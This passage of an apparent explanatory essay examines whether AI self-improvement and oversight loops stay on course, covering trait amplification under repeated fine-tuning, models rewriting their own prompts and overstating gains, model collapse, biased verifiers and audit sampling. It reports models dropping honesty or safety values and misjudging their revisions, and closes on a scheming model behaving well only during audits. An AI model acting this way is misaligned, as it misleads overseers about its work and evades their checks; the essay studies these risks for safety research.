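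The overseer's preferences may be distorted too. Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) gives the examples of an overseer who puts too much weight on a current ideology and one who prefers advisers who confirm existing beliefs. A corrigible AI would serve those preferences. For the outcome to be good, there must also be a basin around people's true values that draws in the overseer and the AI together. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly can also start with errors and still end up close to those values, so corrigibility loses some of its advantage. Dai leaves open how anyone could find out whether the basin exists.

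### Seven traits over repeated training

Experiments have tested a simpler question, whether a trait grows when each model trains on the previous one's output. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait in each model's answers to 12 questions, on a scale up to 100. Roe and colleagues counted the trait as amplified if it scored at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth cycle or later.

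With supervised fine-tuning, each cycle started again from the original model, so only the training text carried the trait forward. Traits mostly faded or stayed the same, in some runs for 20 cycles. When a trait did grow, small changes to the run could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew in one run that started with 24 examples of the trait, but faded almost to nothing with 26. It also didn't grow in any of ten repeats with new random seeds, whereas sycophancy grew in five of ten repeats of another run. When models learned from free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials. Growth usually made the text less coherent, and one very optimistic model wrote almost nothing except emojis.

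Preference training was more worrying. In each cycle, DPO used the latest model's answers as the preferred examples and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The answers often remained coherent, though their sentences became shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original model, traits mostly stopped growing.

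The DPO loss helps to explain this. With unlimited data and training, one continual cycle would produce

πⱼ(y) ∝ πⱼ₋₁(y) × (πⱼ₋₁(y) / π₀(y))^(1/β),

where π₀ is the original model, πⱼ is the model after cycle j, and β sets the penalty for change. If training has already made an answer more likely relative to its rivals than it was originally, the next cycle pushes it further in the same direction.

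Restarting from the original model replaces the first factor with π₀(y), but under the formula the trait would still grow whenever β is below 1. Restarting therefore probably worked because each cycle was too short to approach that formula's solution. The only restarted setup in which a trait grew combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, which fits this explanation. Even there, growth stopped after the second cycle. Restarting may protect less if each cycle is much longer.

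In the recurrence, *a* usually stayed at or below 1 when models were fine-tuned from a fresh start, but continual preference training often pushed it above 1. The result for continual training is more relevant to Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models, which used DPO from one version to the next. Roe and colleagues used small datasets, single-turn prompts and two families of open models, so results could differ in leading laboratories' training systems.

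The traits that faded moved back towards those of the original model, where each cycle started. This also doesn't show that models return to an intended goal, because if the original model had a flaw, starting from it again would restore that flaw.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, studied models that repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. The weights didn't change. Six models from 2024 and 2025 started with an empty prompt. Each time, the model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it was finished. Depending on the run, Stroganov told the model to improve itself, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it chose. Nearly all of the 54 runs were limited to 20 rewrites.

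The stated principles were fairly stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most of each model's nine runs, usually from the first prompt onward. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rewrites, and the prompt still expressed these values. No model adopted deception or power-seeking as a value.

Twenty-two of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier prompt had included. In one Claude Sonnet 4.5 run, the prompt shrank from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." On average, 99% of a run's prompts mentioned the user when the model's assigned aim was to improve, compared with 31% when it was to become happier.

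To test whether the changes affected behaviour, Stroganov compared answers written under successive prompts in the improvement runs. The same model judged both answers, using the older prompt as its instructions, without being told which prompt had produced which answer. If its choice changed when the answers switched places, they counted as indistinguishable.

| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
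|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

About 30% of the distinct words in a typical GPT-4o prompt were new, and the model described its rewrites as major advances, yet the judge found no reliable difference in its answers. GPT-5.1 kept adopting prompts that made its answers worse. In 631 notes and explanations, no model mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. These models were poor overseers of their own revisions, but the comparison measured only the quality of their answers, not whether they remained honest or safe.

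Stroganov did find a weak form of attraction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the values named in final prompts from the same model overlapped by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.48 for prompts from different models. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers. So the models tended to return to the values they already had from training, which would preserve flawed values as well as good ones.

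### What a drift measure can detect

Style, stated principles and behaviour can change separately. GPT-4o changed its wording with no detectable effect on its answers. Similarly, a model's stated principles could still include honesty after it began to leave out bad news, and a study of its prompts would not detect the change.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index for models that repeatedly revise their work. The index combines changes in the output's meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). Sahoo and colleagues fitted these weights to human judgments of drift on a small set of tasks. The system stops revising if the index exceeds 0.44. On 189 tasks, the index for Qwen3-8B averaged 0.32 for code, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness. Quality scores rose by 18.3%, 16.8% and 3.8% respectively.

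Despite its name, the index measures changes in output and can't identify the goal behind them. Correcting a wrong answer changes its meaning, so an improvement can count as drift. A dangerous change can be very small, such as removing "not" from a safety warning. If each component runs from 0 to 1 and the index adds them with these weights, even a complete change of meaning would score only 0.38 by itself, which is below the limit. Separate checks for particular faults were more informative. They found 170 violations on the truthfulness tasks, including 91 fabrications, even though average drift there was within the limit.

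Pope suggests a way to find changes in a model's behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Researchers would collect many conversations from the old and new models, group them by content and have another model label the groups. If 90% of a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the new model, training had probably made it more favourable to geese. People would still have to decide whether the change was good.

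### An experiment that would test the basin

None of these experiments tests Christiano's claim, because no model in them was trying to help an overseer repair the model's own goals. Anthropic's automated researchers come closer to testing it. Their best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, held up in a multi-turn audit and worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This shows that models can help repair known flaws in other models, but not that a model with a flawed goal would reveal its own flaw.

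A direct test could use a rule that people agree on and can check, such as one requiring an agent to tell its user when a step has failed. Researchers would train copies of a corrigible model to break the rule in 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of cases. Each copy would then help design its successor's training, for ten rounds or more, while the researchers measured violations on cases kept outside the loop. If there is a basin, the copies that start with few violations should all fall to the same low rate, while those that start beyond its edge should stay where they are or get worse.

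The experiment would need one comparison group of models with the same flaws but no training to welcome correction, and another in which developers make repairs without the model's help. The rule should also differ from the original model's default behavior. Otherwise, a return to that default could be mistaken for attraction to the intended goal.

An experiment to test the critics' predictions should include some violations that occur only in conditions the repair process never covers, such as when the agent has more powerful tools or believes that nobody will check its work. If Gillen is right, the visible violations will fall and the hidden ones will remain. If the hidden ones also fell because the models reported them without being asked, that would be strong evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky's concern about greater intelligence would still be open, so researchers should repeat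 the experiment with increasingly capable models and see whether the range of starting points from which they recover gets wider or narrower.

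## How much outside checking keeps the loop on course

Optimists and sceptics both accept that true information from outside the loop helps. They disagree about how much a loop needs and whether anyone can supply it for the hardest tasks.

### Model collapse and the reply

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning about training models on text or images generated by earlier models. It defined "model collapse" as a process in which each generation learns from its predecessor's output and gradually loses the original distribution. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model trains on 1,000 texts sampled from its predecessor. The first batch has a 37% chance of never mentioning the disease. If the next model then never writes about it, no later model can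 learn about it without data from outside the loop.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on real text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, was 34 for the first model and rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. When they added back a random 10% of the original data each time, performance worsened only slightly.

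Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such experiments discard the old data in every round, whereas developers tend to add to it. In a simple regression model, if E is the first model's error, the error after n rounds is

n × E if each round's data replace the last, and

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E if the data accumulate.

After ten rounds, the error is 10E if new data replace the old and 1.55E if data accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6 times E, or about 1.64E. This is because the newest batch in round n makes up only 1/n of the data, so the effect of its noise on the squared error shrinks to 1/n². In language models trained on children's stories, error likewise rose when data were replaced but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. In image generators, accumulation slowed the rise in error but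 didn't stop it.

### Consistency, improvement and collapse

Keeping the original data limits the damage, but a loop meant to improve needs more than that. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, worked out what happens when each round also includes fresh true data. Their model estimates the probability of each possible next word. In round t it trains on nₜ examples, of which a share αₜ comes from the true distribution and the rest from the previous model. Its expected squared error is

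Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ) × R₀ + ((nₜ − 1)/nₜ) × (1 − αₜ)² × Rₜ₋₁.

The first term is the sampling error of the new batch, and the second is the error inherited from the previous model. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Consistency:** the error approaches zero. This happens if the true share stays above some fixed positive level and the batches grow without limit.
- **Improvement:** the error ends no higher than the first model's. If the true share is shrinking, it is enough for each batch to exceed the last by a factor of about 1/(αₜ(2 − αₜ)), which is 5.3 when αₜ is 10%.
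- **Collapse:** the error ends above the first model's. This happens if the batch size and the true share both stay fixed, unless all the data are true.

The table shows the final error with 100 examples in every round.

| Fresh true data in each round | Final error, as a multiple of the first model's |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 34 |
| 10% | 5.05 |
| 50% | 1.33 |
| 100% | 1 |

A little true data removes most of the damage, but even when half the data is true, the resulting model is no better than the first. If 10% of the data is true and the batch doubles every round, the error rises to 1.3 times the first model's, falls below the first model's in round five, and reaches 0.31 times that level by round ten. A developer who stopped after two rounds would see a higher error than the first model's and conclude that the loop was failing.

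The share of true data can even shrink towards zero. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove consistency if the shares add up to infinity and the values of 1/nₜ add up to a finite number. For example, the share could be 1/t with t² examples in round t. Round 10 would then have 10 true examples out of 100, and round 100 would have 100 out of 10,000. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, also show that the sum of the shares matters. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the influence of the starting error eventually vanishes, but if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of it remains.

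Researchers disagree about whether mixing in real data prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result that collapse persists in mixed data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that grows over the rounds. A loop that settles at five times its starting error has collapsed by Bakshi and Chakraborty's definition, but not by Gerstgrasser's.

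Applying these formulas to an overseer's labels is an inference, and the formulas leave out systematic bias. Suppose a grader's preference for long answers adds a bias c in every round, and a share α of the labels is true. Each round changes the total bias from d to (1 − α)(d + c), and the total settles at c(1 − α)/α. With 10% true labels, the total bias settles at nine times the bias added in one round, regardless of batch size.

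Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove that without fresh true data, no later model can beat the best possible use of the original data. Self-training can still bring gains, because new unlabelled photographs are fresh data and a self-rewarding model spends extra computation on what it already knows. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that in linear regression, repeated self-training first removes noise and then loses real patterns, and that a developer can estimate the best stopping point without outside validation. Nobody has shown that this works for language models.

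### When the checker is biased or out of date

An outside verifier can check the loop by accepting or rejecting what the model produces, without supplying training data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, for linear regression, a loop filtered this way moves towards the verifier's beliefs as long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change where the loop ends up.

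If the verifier's belief is one unit from the truth, a model that starts three units away will improve until it is one unit away, but a model that starts half a unit away will get worse. Yi and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits, starting from 500 real images. After 40 rounds with a verifier trained on 60,000 images, the generator had improved to 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

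A verifier can also become unreliable as the model changes. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied an image generator that scores how well its own pictures match their prompts. With a frozen judge, the scores it gave itself rose while its score on GenEval, an outside test of the same ability, fell by 7.6 points. The GenEval score fell by 9.4 points when the judge shared the generator's changing weights. The frozen judge's correlation with a panel of outside models dropped from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator drifted. Retraining the judge on its own labels helped less each time.

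Chen and Pan repaired the loop by freezing the judge after a short warm-up and sending one picture in 16 to the outside panel. They chose pictures that an updated copy of the judge scored much higher than the frozen one did. On two generators and two tests, this beat a system in which an outside judge scored every picture. So a small amount of checking can be enough if the developer chooses well what to check. But the panel consisted of models trained on human preferences, and another task could need a very different amount of checking. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey, notes that nobody has worked out the minimum rate of outside information that sustains improvement.

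### The winner's curse

True labels can also mislead a developer who uses too few of them to choose between candidates. Suppose four versions of a model each answer half of all questions correctly, and their luck on a test is independent. The highest of their four scores will average about 63% on a 16-question test and about 53% on a 256-question test. Choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as quality, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

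In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, tested them on a small set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. The table shows how much the loop overstated its gain when it accepted a change in the first round.

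| Test questions | Overstatement | Predicted by their model of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

The averages hide errors of several points on individual tasks.

Most loops reuse the same test questions, so a version that won by luck keeps its inflated score. After 11 to 20 rounds, scores were inflated by 13.6 points with 16 questions and by 1.7 with 256. A later version has to beat the inflated score, so real improvements may be rejected. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, but they couldn't isolate how much harm it did.

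Stricter rules for accepting changes also did not help over whole runs. One rule estimated each candidate's true gain from pilot data, and another chose a winner on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 questions, they finished 2.1 and 1.6 points, respectively, behind keeping the highest-scoring candidate, though neither difference was statistically significant. A conventional significance test missed most of the available gain on one task. Drawing new questions every round did not raise the final gain either, but Hu and Tang tried this in only one setting, with three runs.

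Even with fresh questions, the loop can lose accuracy when most changes are harmful, as they were after the first round. Suppose every proposed change lowers true accuracy by two points, and the measured difference has a standard error of eight points. A loop that tests one proposal per round will accept 40% of them and lose an average of 0.8 points per round, even though every accepted change appears to be a gain. With 16 times as many questions, the standard error is two points and the average loss falls to about 0.3 points per round.

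Larger test sets reliably brought the loops' reported gains closer to the true gains, but they raised true accuracy only on some tasks. A separate audit takes less checking. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as many real gains. These loops changed instructions rather than weights, so the size of the effect may differ in training.

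### A baseline of no improvement

Even tests on unused questions can show gains that never happened. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a copy of Qwen3-8B, with no further training, twice on competition mathematics, allowing 128 attempts per problem each time. The model failed every attempt at 25 problems in the first test, then solved 7 of them at least once in the second. A researcher who had trained the model between the tests could easily have reported those 7 as new abilities.

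Requiring two correct answers did not fully fix this. It excluded the seven problems, which had only one each, but over 110 comparisons between untrained copies, 5.8% of unsolved problems still passed. Xu and colleagues instead pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem, then tested each problem for a statistically significant rise. When they held out each evaluation in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model, this method found no false gains.

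They then compared sources of training data on the 22 problems the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Learning from a stronger outside model improved 8 to 11 of these. Three forms of self-training, including one that used the true answers to select the model's correct solutions, improved none, one or two. Selecting with true answers is limited to solutions the model has already found, whereas an outside model can supply new ones. The evidence was inconclusive for the ten problems the untrained model never solved.

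On 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, self-training with true answers raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but made the model fail 106 problems it had usually solved before. The same baseline, an untrained model, typically appeared to lose only 8, so self-training caused real losses.

Separate training runs can give different results too. Self-training on majority votes changed accuracy on the competition problems by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs. Yet Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that only 22% of 90 studies of recursive self-improvement repeated the whole loop and audited the results at least twice. Only 60% tested their systems on tasks never used to select changes.

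### What each kind of check can reach

The sources of outside truth differ in how far they reach and in what they miss.

| Source | Tasks it can reach | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Statements in a formal language | A formal statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
| Program tests | Software with a clear specification | Faults on inputs nobody tried |
| Experiments | Predictions about measurable effects | Effects that are slow, rare or too dangerous to provoke |
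| Human audits | Anything people can understand, including values | Mistakes that people share or can't recognise |

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee because it examines every step, so a persuasive but invalid argument can't pass. People still have to confirm that the theorem being proved is the one they wanted. Program tests are weaker because they check only a sample of a program's behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, yet the robot never completed the task.

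Experiments can check answers outside mathematics and software, but the time they take limits the loop. If it takes ten years to learn which transit system is better, a developer can't wait for the result before training the next overseer. Some parts of the plan may still be quick to check. A program can confirm that the timetable is feasible, and engineers can test the brakes, but neither check can settle how much noise residents should tolerate in return for shorter journeys.

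Many of the tasks that matter most in alignment, such as deciding whether a summary is honest or a research plan is safe, still depend on human judgment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI review can't replace human understanding unless someone shows that the review is adequate. Optimists can reply that AI critics make it easier for people to find mistakes. That argument is good when a person can confirm the mistakes a critic points out, but much weaker when neither can tell whether something is a mistake.

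### What a budget of true labels can detect

Suppose a developer can afford to check n randomly chosen judgments and knows that each check is correct. If the overseer's error rate is p, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the number of checks, n, must be about 3/p, where p is the error rate. That means 300 checks for an error rate of 1%, and 30,000 for one in 10,000. Finding no errors in 300 checks shows only that the rate is probably below 1%.

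Detecting a small change in accuracy takes more labels than detecting a common error. If two successive models differ in correctness on 10% of questions, 400 labelled questions measure the change in accuracy with a standard error of about 1.6 points. A loss of half a point per round would be too small to detect between successive models. After ten rounds the loss would be five points, or about three standard errors if the first and latest models also differed on only 10% of questions. Developers should therefore compare each new model with the first one as well as with its predecessor. Very small tests can mislead people who take their results at face value. Xu and colleagues saw an apparent ten-point drop in a model's refusals of harmful requests on a set of 10 prompts, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts.

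Errors are hardest to find when they are confined to rare cases. Suppose one case in 1,000 involves a thermal image, and the overseer gets half of those wrong. This adds only 0.05 percentage points to its overall error rate, and 1,000 random checks have a 39% chance of including at least one of these mistakes. A developer who suspected thermal images could check five of them and have a 97% chance of finding a mistake. When few checks are available, it is therefore best to divide the cases into groups and oversample the unusual ones, although this works only for groups that somebody thinks to look for.

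Reviewers' own mistakes make rare errors even harder to find. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct judgments, 6,000 random checks will turn up about 120 false alarms and three real errors. A second reviewer can tell them apart if the first reviewer's mistakes were careless. But if all the reviewers share a misconception, more labels will just repeat the same mistake.

Random checks also rely on the overseer behaving the same way whether or not anyone is checking. A scheming model that can recognise an audit may make no errors during it, so even a million correct labels would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. To estimate its behaviour elsewhere, the developer would have to sample real work after the model has finished it, without giving the model any sign of which cases people will check.
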